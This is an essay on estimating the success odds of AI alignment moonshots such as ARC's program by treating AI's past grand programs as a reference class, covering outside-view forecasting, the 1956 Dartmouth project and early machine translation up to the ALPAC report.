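# AI's past grand programs as a guide to the odds of alignment moonshots

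## What a success prior is, and why AI's own history is used to set one

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are very capable. Much of the work on it is incremental. Researchers adjust how they train a model, test it for bad behavior, and build monitors to catch what the tests missed. An alignment moonshot is a research program meant to solve a central alignment problem outright, with a low chance of success but a very large benefit if it works. People who fund such programs, or consider spending years working on one, need some idea of how often they succeed. A success prior is the probability of success they assign to a program before examining its particular merits. One proposal is to estimate this prior from the history of AI, because researchers have launched several very ambitious programs since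 the 1950s and announced what they would achieve, often by a given date.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research organization, is pursuing a current moonshot. It plans to work out why a neural network behaves as it does in training, predict from that how it will behave in new situations, and use the predictions to train safer models. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that it has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own labor obsolete. His reasons come mostly from the plan itself, which bets that every computation has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. He also cites mathematicians' long record of explaining surprising phenomena, but that record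 doesn't show how often ambitious research programs succeed.

### The outside view

Psychology provides the reason for asking that question first. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how other novels have sold. People favor singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. In planning, this leads to what the report calls the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate time and cost that persists even when underestimates are penalized.

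Part of the trouble is that small risks add up. Suppose any of ten independent mishaps, such as a strike, bad weather or a late delivery, could delay a building's opening, and each has a 5% probability. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Planners who consider the mishaps one by one tend to miss this, because each looks too unlikely to worry about. The remedy is to ask instead how long similar buildings usually take. Forecasters call this the outside view, and they call reasoning from the details of the plan the inside view.

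In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write an Israeli high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how much longer they needed, and their answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this when he gave his own optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier. The team carried on anyway. The book took eight years, and by then the ministry had lost interest and nobody used it. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the result a fluke. He defends forecasting from past cases on the more general ground that a well-chosen set of them shows roughly where the answer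 lies.

The teams that Fox recalled were a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the odds of a new one. The share of them that succeeded, here about 60%, is the base rate. A forecaster would start from 60% for a new textbook team and adjust for anything else they knew about it. Fox rated Kahneman's team a little below average, which would have lowered the estimate slightly.

How large the adjustment should be depends on how well first impressions predict results in the field concerned. If they predict nothing, Kahneman and Tversky argue, the forecast should equal the class average whatever the impression; if they predict perfectly, it should equal the impression. In between, the simplest rule that fits is

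forecast = class average + r × (impression − class average),

where r runs from 0 (impressions are worthless) to 1 (they are always right). Say that novels of a certain type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor's enthusiasm points to 20,000, and r is 0.25. The forecast is then 4,000 + 0.25 × 16,000, or 8,000 copies. For a research program with an untried method r is presumably low, since even specialists have had little chance to learn which promising ideas work out. The lower it is, the more the starting number matters.

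In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) turned the idea into a procedure for planners called reference class forecasting. The planner picks a class of past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. The class has to be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Transport planners can find classes that meet both requirements. Flyvbjerg reports average errors in cost forecasts of about 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, with no improvement over seventy years.

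Nobody has figures like that for attempts to solve a scientific problem for the first time. Flyvbjerg grants that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky go further and call some forecasts essentially unique, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia, because the expert has only the case itself to go on. A forecast of when alignment will be solved could well belong in the same category. But they also suggest forecasting a different quantity, which sometimes gets around the problem. For example, the percentages by which two unrelated products went over budget are easier to compare than their development costs, because overruns reflect how realistic the planners were. Similarly, a translation machine and an aligned AI system have little in common as technology, but one can check whether either program did what it announced by the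 date it announced.

### Why AI's own programs

AI's past programs look like the closest reference class because they belong to the same field and set themselves the same open-ended kind of goal. According to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, and the Rockefeller Foundation gave the four proposers $7,500 to begin. ARC's first bet, that every computation has a good explanation, similarly assumes that something very complicated can be described precisely. In both cases, nobody could know at the outset how much work the description would take.

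Alignment moonshots are also said to share the confidence of AI's past programs. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares optimism about alignment to the Dartmouth proposal's hope of a significant advance in one summer. He argues that people trying something for the first time have no veterans to warn them, because veterans ordinarily learn their pessimism from failure. With very powerful AI, the first big failure might kill everyone, so he wants alignment researchers to adopt that pessimism before they fail. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the general point again in their book on superintelligent AI, and Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their remark that early over-optimism is normal in a scientific community. The argument is about researchers' attitudes, uses only Dartmouth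 from AI's past programs, and gives no base rate.

The closest thing to a systematic check is Muehlhauser (2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* addresses a related question, whether AI's record of hype should lead people to discount current forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Famous overpromises should therefore be checked against the original document before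 they are counted as broken promises. Muehlhauser also judged that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow commercial systems, so it would be unfair to hold every program of that decade to the standard of human-level intelligence.

Organizations also differ in how confident they are. One that gives itself a one-in-ten chance of success has already made some of the correction that an outside view would supply.

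*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* compares the possible difficulty of alignment to that of the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It argues that alignment could quite possibly be as hard as Apollo, but doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP. These comparisons are meant to gauge difficulty, not to serve as reference classes. A funder who used them as reference classes would get very different priors, because Apollo met its deadline and P versus NP remains unsolved after half a century of attempts. AI's own programs are closer in subject to alignment than any of the three, but alignment programs may not fail for the same reasons.

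### Symbolic AI, expert systems and neural networks

Most of the work in the programs usually cited was in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules written by people, and reasons by applying the rules. For example, if a symbolic program stores the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that the mother of a parent is a grandmother, it can derive that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Anyone can follow the steps, but someone has to write down everything the program needs, including things so obvious that they are easy to overlook.

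An expert system is a symbolic program that applies if-then rules, taken from specialists, to a narrow field. The first commercial success was R1, which configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. A rule in such a system might add a controller to any order that lists a disk drive without one. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, and by 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 more in development. So symbolic AI worked, and earned money, in fields narrow enough for specialists to spell out the rules.

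A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers and contains no such rules. A training procedure changes the numbers little by little until the network gives the right outputs for many examples. Between symbolic AI and neural networks came statistical methods, which fit simpler models to large collections of examples. By the end of the 2000s, the leading systems for translation, speech recognition and image recognition already relied on these methods. Neural networks displaced them during the 2010s, and today's language models are neural networks.

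### Four measures of success

Fox's textbook teams show how much a base rate depends on what counts as success. About 60% of them finished. None finished within the two years that Kahneman's team had allowed itself, so by that standard the base rate was zero. AI's programs raise the same difficulty and a further one, because in some cases other people reached the goal decades later in a different way. Four measures keep these outcomes apart:

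- On-time success: the program reached its stated goal by the stated date, with its own method.
- Late success: the program's own method reached the stated goal, but after the stated date.
- Success by other means: somebody reached the stated goal later, with a method the program did not use.
- By-products: the program produced useful results other than its stated goal, such as tools, trained people or narrower systems.

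In an invented example, a postal service starts a ten-year program in 1970 to build a machine that reads handwritten addresses, and its engineers write rules describing the strokes of each letter. By 1980 the machine can read neat capitals but not ordinary handwriting, and the postal service closes the program. In the 1990s another laboratory trains a neural network on a large collection of envelopes, and the network reads nearly all of them. The postal program counts as a success by other means, because a different method achieved its goal. It is neither an on-time nor a late success, because its own rules never did the job. If sorting offices kept using the scanner its engineers built, the program also has a by-product. If the rules had started to work in 1988, the program would have been a late success.

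Success by other means is evidence that the goal was attainable, but it gives a funder no reason to think that backing the original program was a good bet. Lateness may do far more harm in alignment than in sorting mail. Christiano's 10% has a deadline, the arrival of broadly superhuman AI, and a solution that comes after people have lost control of such systems would be of little use.

### The choice of the five programs

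The reference class consists of five programs: the Dartmouth summer project; the early American effort at machine translation, from 1954 to 1966; Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan for a new kind of computer; DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed at military uses of AI; and Cyc, begun in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. These are the programs people usually cite when they argue that AI overpromises. Several are famous largely because they disappointed, so using them risks selection bias, the error that arises when the choice of cases depends on how they turned out. Muehlhauser met the same problem with a collection of 65 published AI forecasts, which he thought might be heavily biased because most of them had been easy for the searchers to find. Five programs are also very few for a base rate, since changing the verdict on one moves the share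 of successes by twenty percentage points.

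## The Dartmouth summer project, 1955–1956

The Dartmouth summer project was the smallest and shortest of the five programs. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten men for a two-month study in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy was a young mathematician at Dartmouth College. His co-proposers were Marvin Minsky, a junior fellow at Harvard; Nathaniel Rochester, a designer of the IBM 701 computer; and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who had founded information theory.

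### What the proposers promised

The proposers conjectured that a precise enough description of intelligence would let a machine simulate it. On that basis, the group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The proposers expected much less by the end of the summer. They thought that a well-chosen group, working together, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these four problems. They didn't say how large an advance had to be to count as significant, and they didn't specify a test for any of the four abilities.

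They then sketched seven areas of work. Two concerned computing in general: how to write better programs for existing machines, and how to measure the amount of calculation a problem needs, in order to tell efficient methods from trying every possible answer. The other five were how a computer could use language, how a network of simulated neurons could form concepts, how a machine could improve itself, how it could form abstractions from sensory data, and whether creative thinking is competent thinking with some guided randomness. Most entries are short and tentative. On language, they admitted that nobody had formulated their main idea precisely or worked out examples.

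They granted that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they saw the main obstacle as "our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines, not as "lack of machine capacity". If they were right, it made sense to pay for a summer of hard thinking. Their judgment looks mistaken now, since today's neural networks need vastly more computing power than any machine of 1955 could supply.

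The Dartmouth proposers did not promise to solve AI in a summer, although the story is often told that way. Hertog (2026), in the *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine*, writes that the scientists came "to crack the problem of how to make intelligent machines", and quotes McCarthy as hoping to have a model of such a machine almost ready for programming by the summer of 1956. But Minsky wrote that sentence, in the proposal's statement of his own research plans, about one particular learning machine that would build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting. The Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences* says the proposers hoped to prove their conjecture, but they only meant to proceed from it.

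The exaggeration has some basis, though. Half a century later, McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* that he had hoped for a breakthrough towards human-level AI. He and Shannon had recently collected papers for a volume that Shannon wanted to give a modest title, and McCarthy was disappointed by how few of them dealt with intelligent machines. He deliberately chose a bolder name for the summer project, "artificial intelligence", to commit it openly to that goal.

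His reason for expecting so much from one summer was weaker, a kind of outside view based on a single case. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled hearing of a summer study on some defense topic, run by the RAND Corporation, that people considered a success. He reasoned that several people working full time on AI for a summer might also make significant progress.

### The summer of 1956

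The proposers budgeted $13,500, although the items they listed add up to $13,000. The foundation granted $7,500. Robert Morison, the foundation official in charge, explained the reduced sum in a letter. He wrote that his colleagues found the new field hard to grasp clearly, and that they were willing to make "a modest gamble" on it but hesitated to risk a substantial amount. Grace Solomonoff includes the letter in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, where she uses the notes of her husband, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, and of other participants to reconstruct what followed.

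In May 1956 McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven participants, six of whom were to stay for the whole period. Two of the six never came. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for all of the roughly eight weeks, from about 18 June to 17 August. Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty names, but many came for a day or less, and the daily sessions usually had three to about eight people. In the fifth week the group consisted of the same four people.

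The participants didn't work on a common problem either. In March Minsky had predicted that the group would begin with unprecedented agreement on philosophy and language. On 7 August, with less than two weeks left, McCarthy was still asking the others whether they would work on chess together. Minsky was firmly against it and wanted to work on geometry. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook but would go along with chess if nobody had a better idea. Nothing came of the proposal, and the summer was, as Grace Solomonoff writes, more like an eight-week conference party than a directed research project.

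McCarthy explained this differently at different times. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* he listed the reduced grant first, but said the main reason was that the participants had their own research agendas and kept to them. In *The Dartmouth Conference*, which he wrote from memory, he put more emphasis on timing, because the money came only in December, when most people already had firm plans for the summer. He also doubted that the group had spent all of the $7,500. If it hadn't, a larger grant would probably not have helped much.

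Nobody wrote a report on the summer, and McCarthy called its direct scientific results meager, though perhaps no more so than those of many conferences. But several lines of work started there. Minsky suggested a program that would prove geometry theorems using a diagram, to avoid wasting time on statements that were false in the figure. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working prover by 1959. McCarthy learned about list processing, a way of storing symbols in chains that a program can easily rearrange, and used it to develop Lisp, which was the main programming language of AI for decades. Ray Solomonoff wrote 175 pages on how a machine could learn to predict from examples. A remark McCarthy made that summer helped lead him to algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction that gives the most weight to the shortest description of the data.

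The new name also helped to establish a field. McCarthy recalled that when he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, they met with enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. His account is hard to reconcile with Hertog's statement that research funding dried up when the workshop failed to deliver.

### The Logic Theorist

The summer project contributed little to the most impressive work shown at Dartmouth. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came for only a few days, but McCarthy remembered them as the stars of the event. With Cliff Shaw, they had designed the Logic Theorist, a program for finding proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Simon's memory of the program's first run, one evening in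 January 1956. Simon and Newell gave index cards to Simon's wife and three children and some graduate students, so that each person acted as one component of the program.

The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. If substituting symbols in an axiom or a known theorem produced the statement, the proof was finished. If not, the program looked for a known result of the form "if A, then the statement" and tried to prove A instead. The number of possible chains of these steps grows very quickly, so the program relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the search but do not guarantee a proof.

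At the time of the workshop, the Logic Theorist had apparently been run only by hand, although McCarthy later remembered its results as coming from a computer. In later runs on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the figure people usually cite. It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14.

It is unclear how much this demonstrated about problem solving. The logician Hao Wang spent the summer of 1958 at IBM writing a program to prove the same kind of theorem, and published the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). His method removes one logical connective, such as "not" or "or", at each step until only letters remain. For example, to prove that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false, it removes each "not" by moving the negated part to the other side, which gives "if P, then P or Q". Splitting the "or"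 then leaves P on both sides, which completes the proof. Because each step simplifies the statement, the procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample.

The Logic Theorist took 12 minutes to prove that theorem, and Wang's program took about 3 seconds. Wang's program proved all 52 theorems in under 5 minutes, and more than 200 in about 37 minutes. The two programs ran on different computers, and Wang expected people to object that the approaches were too different to compare. Newell and Simon were also interested in how people reason, and at Dartmouth they compared the Logic Theorist's output with records of students working on the same kind of task. Still, Wang's result suggests that this part of logic was easy for a machine with the right method, and that success there was weak evidence about harder problems.

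### Scoring the two readings

Whether Dartmouth succeeded depends on whether one judges it by the advance its proposers forecast or by the four abilities they hoped machines would eventually have.

Taken literally, the project's goal required a significant advance on one problem by the end of the summer. The Logic Theorist might qualify as an advance, but Newell and Simon had designed it months earlier and would have done so without Dartmouth. Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction is a better candidate. In May McCarthy had told the foundation that the group would concentrate on programming a machine to form concepts and generalizations, which is close to the subject of Solomonoff's paper, and Solomonoff circulated the paper before the summer ended. A strict scorer might not count it, because he published the full theory only in 1964. Solomonoff was not impressed with the project at the time.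 His notes describe it as not "very suggestive" and list among its benefits an idea of how poor most thought in the field was.

The proposers' forecast of an advance was also conditional on a selected group working together for a summer, and no group did. This excuses the forecast more than the project, because bringing the group together was part of what they had asked the foundation to pay for. On balance, the project seems to have narrowly met its literal aim on time, largely because the proposers had set that aim so low.

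On the ambitious reading, the project came nowhere near its goals in 1956, and much the same was true for a long time afterwards. In 2006 McCarthy wrote that nobody had achieved human-level AI and that there was still no well-accepted, plausible plan for reaching it. Hertog describes an interview from the same year in which Ray Solomonoff burst out laughing when recalling McCarthy's hope to "get something really going by the end of the conference".

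As of 2026, machines plainly use language, and Hertog mentions people who consult AI therapists or fall in love with chatbots. AI systems also solve problems that only people could solve in 1955, including writing software and proving new mathematical theorems. Abstraction is harder to judge without a test. On a mailing list attached to the proposal, McCarthy defined the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. Language models meet that standard with many abstract concepts that nobody defined for them. AI systems have only partly achieved self-improvement. They write much of the code that companies use to build newer systems, but people still direct the work.

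So other people have largely reached the ambitious goals, about seventy years later. Whether this is a late success or success by other means depends on what one takes the project's method to have been. Simulated neurons were among the seven areas of work, and Minsky's plan for a machine that learns by trial and error and builds a model of its surroundings sounds fairly modern. However, Rochester reported in the proposal that simulated networks had not yet shown how to solve problems requiring originality, and the summer turned Minsky away from them. He later said Ray Solomonoff's paper led him to replace his neural-network approach with a symbolic one. Today's systems learned their abilities from data, without anyone first writing down the precise description that the conjecture called for, so success by other means is the fairer label.

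The ambitious reading of the proposal is the closer comparison for an alignment moonshot, but the proposers set no date for its goals, so they cannot be said to have missed a deadline. The literal aim did have a date, but it required only a significant advance on one problem, which is closer to what a funder would expect from a good workshop than from a moonshot.

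## Machine translation from the 1954 demonstration to the ALPAC report

The Dartmouth proposal set no date for machines that use language. In January 1954, a year and a half before it was written, Leon Dostert, a Georgetown University linguist who had organized the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, suggested that computers might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Early machine translation is easier to score than Dartmouth because it had this forecast, the government funding that followed and an official review in 1966.

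### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences on punched cards into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page story in the *New York Times*, reported that the system's developers expected quick, accurate and easy translation within a few years.

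The system was tiny. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, six rules, and a little over sixty sentences to translate. Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Dostert's colleague Paul Garvin devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

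Each dictionary entry had at most two English translations and up to three code numbers. One number selected the rule to apply, and the others were cues for the rules attached to neighboring entries. A sentence that journalists liked to quote shows how this worked. In Georgetown's spelling, it reads *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*.

The first word had a single translation, "magnitude", which the program copied out. It split the second word, *ugla*, into the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle", and the ending *-a*. The stem's rule was to check the next entry for a cue, either 221 for the first translation or 222 for the second. The ending carried 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending's own rule was to look back for the cue 23. If the cue was there, the program left the ending untranslated; otherwise, it printed "of" and moved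 it in front of the noun. There was no 23, so the result was "of angle".

The same rule produced "by the relation", "of length" and "of arc" from the endings of the later nouns. The preposition *k* could mean "to" or "for", and a cue on the stem *radyius-* selected "to". The ending of *radyiusu* would have added a second "to", but the cue 23 on *k* made the program omit it. The full output was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius."

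The procedure did not identify nouns, verbs or sentence structure, and Garvin assigned many of the codes to make particular sentences come out right. For example, one Russian verb could mean "appears" or "constitutes", depending on a cue in the word before it. The name Vladimir carried the cue for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" but would have caused an error in any sentence where the verb after "Vladimir" meant "constitutes". The sample also had no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Hutchins concludes that the system could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, but that its designers had tailored the general sentences to the demonstration. When Georgetown set up a full research project, its staff studied the codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

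Dostert's claims were more careful than the headlines. In IBM's press release he called the experiment a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he also said that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact." Unlike some of AI's famous overpromises, this forecast has a contemporary source, the press release, which many newspapers copied word for word. The forecast is hedged and covers only some fields, but its deadline is 1959 at the latest. Dostert also told journalists that about 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

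### Money and a higher goal

Hutchins thinks Dostert's main purpose may have been to attract funds, and he did attract them. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded the Georgetown project through the National Science Foundation, first with about $400,000 over three years and later with nearly $1.5 million more. Other American universities and companies also started projects, as did groups in Britain, Italy and the Soviet Union.

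Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and philosopher, was the first person appointed to work on machine translation, at MIT in 1951. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that in 1952 the field had the equivalent of about three full-time researchers worldwide and spent around $10,000. By 1958 it had 200 to 250 researchers and spent $3 million, half of it in the United States.

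The goal also became more ambitious. According to Hutchins's *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, the first researchers expected poor output and planned for people to edit texts before and after machine translation. From the mid-1950s, most of the field treated editing as temporary and aimed for what Bar-Hillel called fully automatic high-quality translation. By high quality he meant the work of an average qualified translator, including occasional mistakes.

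A year before the demonstration, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, highly accurate translation seemed out of the question in the near future. When he toured the American research groups in late 1958, near the end of the period Dostert had allowed, he found that most had come to agree with him, some very reluctantly, though one team at Georgetown still said it would soon translate Russian automatically and well.

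### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) went further and argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that the goal was unattainable. He based his argument on a simple story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every English reader picks the enclosure at once, and a translator has to do the same, because most languages use different words for the two.

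Researchers hoped to settle such cases by looking at the surrounding words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had argued that enough words on either side would always determine the meaning of the word between them. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, who know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Nothing in the story mentions size. Nearby words can even mislead. A program that learned to read "pen" as a writing tool near "inkstand" would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

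His colleagues' usual response was to suggest giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia, and even an encyclopedia would not be enough. Somebody who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer the right ones at the right time. (Writing down common sense by hand later became a research program of its own, Cyc.)

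Bar-Hillel admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His practical conclusion required only that they occur sometimes, because a human editor then has to check everything. He also warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguity already removed. If each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence has two possible translations on average, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three choices for each of the other four, only 81 renderings (3⁴) remain. But the remaining choices are the hard ones, and Bar-Hillel expected them to take many times the effort already spent.

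So he recommended that a machine and a human editor work together, with the machine offering the editor several options wherever the translation was uncertain. He thought the alternative, smooth text that was right about 95% of the time, was dangerous because readers would have few clues to the errors.

Bar-Hillel correctly identified the knowledge that translation requires, but he was wrong that machines could never have it. Current language models easily interpret his example of the box in the pen. They acquired the relevant knowledge, or something that serves the same purpose, by training on enormous amounts of text, a method he did not consider. He had claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could interpret the example, and Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that fully automatic output would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. For a funder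 in 1960, however, his argument was good advice about the methods then available.

### What ALPAC was asked and what it found

By 1963 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, the three main sponsors, wanted outside advice. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Two of its members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Oettinger (1963) broadly endorsed Bar-Hillel's critique.

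The National Academy of Sciences published the committee's findings as *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee saw two possible reasons to fund such research: it could be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings or better performance. The committee decided that the second reason had motivated most of the funding and judged the work on that basis, which meant studying the government's whole need for translation, mostly from Russian.

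The committee found no shortage of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation bureau, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. About 500 more were looking for work through the employment office in Washington, which had no request for a full-time translator. Scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee was puzzled that agencies wanted to spend large sums on mechanizing "a small and already economically depressed industry" with fewer than 5,000 workers.

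Machine translation was not saving money or time either. The Air Force ran the main operational system, and people edited its output. The edited translations cost about $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $40 for the Air Force's own translators, $33 for outside contractors and about $22 for the Joint Publications Research Service. An average document took 109 days, or 44 if it was urgent, largely because of delays before editing and production. The Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

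Unedited output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per thousand words, but it was slow to read. The committee expressed the trade-off as a formula:

saving = human cost − machine cost − (hourly pay × number of readers × extra reading time).

Machine translation saved $13.97 per thousand words before counting readers' time. Each reader needed an extra 0.08 hours per thousand words, which cost 80 cents at $10 an hour, so machine translation was cheaper for up to 17 readers. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations, and with 175 readers machine translation would cost about $126 more per thousand words. That figure assumes that everyone who received a copy read it in full, which is doubtful, since the committee complained elsewhere about translations that nobody read.

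Committee member John Carroll, a psychologist, tested translation quality. He took 144 sentences from a Russian book about machines and thought, each in six translations, three by people and three by machines. The raters were eighteen Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian and eighteen people who read scientific Russian, and nobody saw two versions of the same sentence. They first rated how intelligible each sentence was, from 1 (hopeless) to 9 (perfectly clear). Then they read the original, or a careful translation of it, and rated how much it added to their understanding, to measure what the version they had first rated had lost.

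The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. The six translations ranked in nearly the same order when rated for lost meaning. Some machine-translated sentences scored better than some human-translated ones, but every machine translation was clearly worse on average than every human one.

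In a separate test for the Air Force, readers worked 21% more slowly with unedited machine translations of physics papers than with human translations, and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Editing the machine translations reduced the gaps to 11% and 13%.

Many of the errors were of the kind that Bar-Hillel had described. IBM researchers counted the corrections that editors made to four machine-translated articles, and in two of the articles more than half of the corrections involved words with several meanings. In an article on space biology, the Air Force system wrote "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues".

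The committee concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation," but it didn't call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible one day, but thought nobody could predict when researchers would have the basic knowledge for it. The committee agreed that researchers should continue, but for the sake of science.

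The ALPAC report recommended funding computational linguistics and faster, cheaper human translation instead of practical machine translation. Pierce thought computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, deserved $2.5 to $3 million a year at four or five centers. One way to speed up human translation was to give translators computer-made glossaries. At a translation agency of the West German armed forces, translators without such a glossary had needed 66% more time on average than those who had one.

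### Was the committee fair?

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, criticizes the committee for considering only American government users and translation from Russian, and for ignoring the needs of international business. Hutchins also objects that the committee called eleven neat sentences attributed to the 1954 demonstration more readable than the output of recent systems, two of them still experimental. The recent systems had to translate a real, unprepared article, while the 1954 system handled only sentences chosen in advance.

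The committee also used its evidence on editing selectively. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. In the main text, the committee instead quoted at length one translator who disliked the task.

Hutchins also disputes the committee's best-known figure, the $20 million it said the government had spent on machine translation in ten years. The total included conferences, the committee's own expenses, linguistic research with little connection to translation, and Air Force money that probably went largely to computer equipment. He puts the real amount closer to $12 or $13 million.

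Some evidence also suggests that crude output was more useful than the committee thought. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had a Georgetown system, and its director of Russian translation, Michael Zarechnak, reports in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Lehmann and Stachowitz, 1971) that American scientists readily understood the rough translations. Zarechnak had helped develop the system, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

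None of this undermines the main finding. Hutchins himself grants that the translations were poor and didn't seem to justify the spending, and that the committee was right to favor aids for translators and basic research. The committee's forecast was also more accurate than those of its critics. Soon after the report came out, R. Ross Macdonald, the director of the Georgetown project, predicted freely usable machine translation within four or five years. In 1971 Lehmann and Stachowitz, with Air Force funding and advice from twenty experts, again recommended support for the research because they thought quality translation was achievable in the near future. A quarter century later, Hutchins still found that people had to revise the output of every commercial system before it was fit to publish.

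### From rules to language models

Machine translation research in the United States was already declining before the ALPAC report, which is usually said to have ended it. Georgetown's funding stopped in 1963, and the projects at the University of Washington and Harvard also ended before the committee reported. Large-scale government funding disappeared for about twenty years after the report, but a few projects continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Research also carried on in Europe and Japan.

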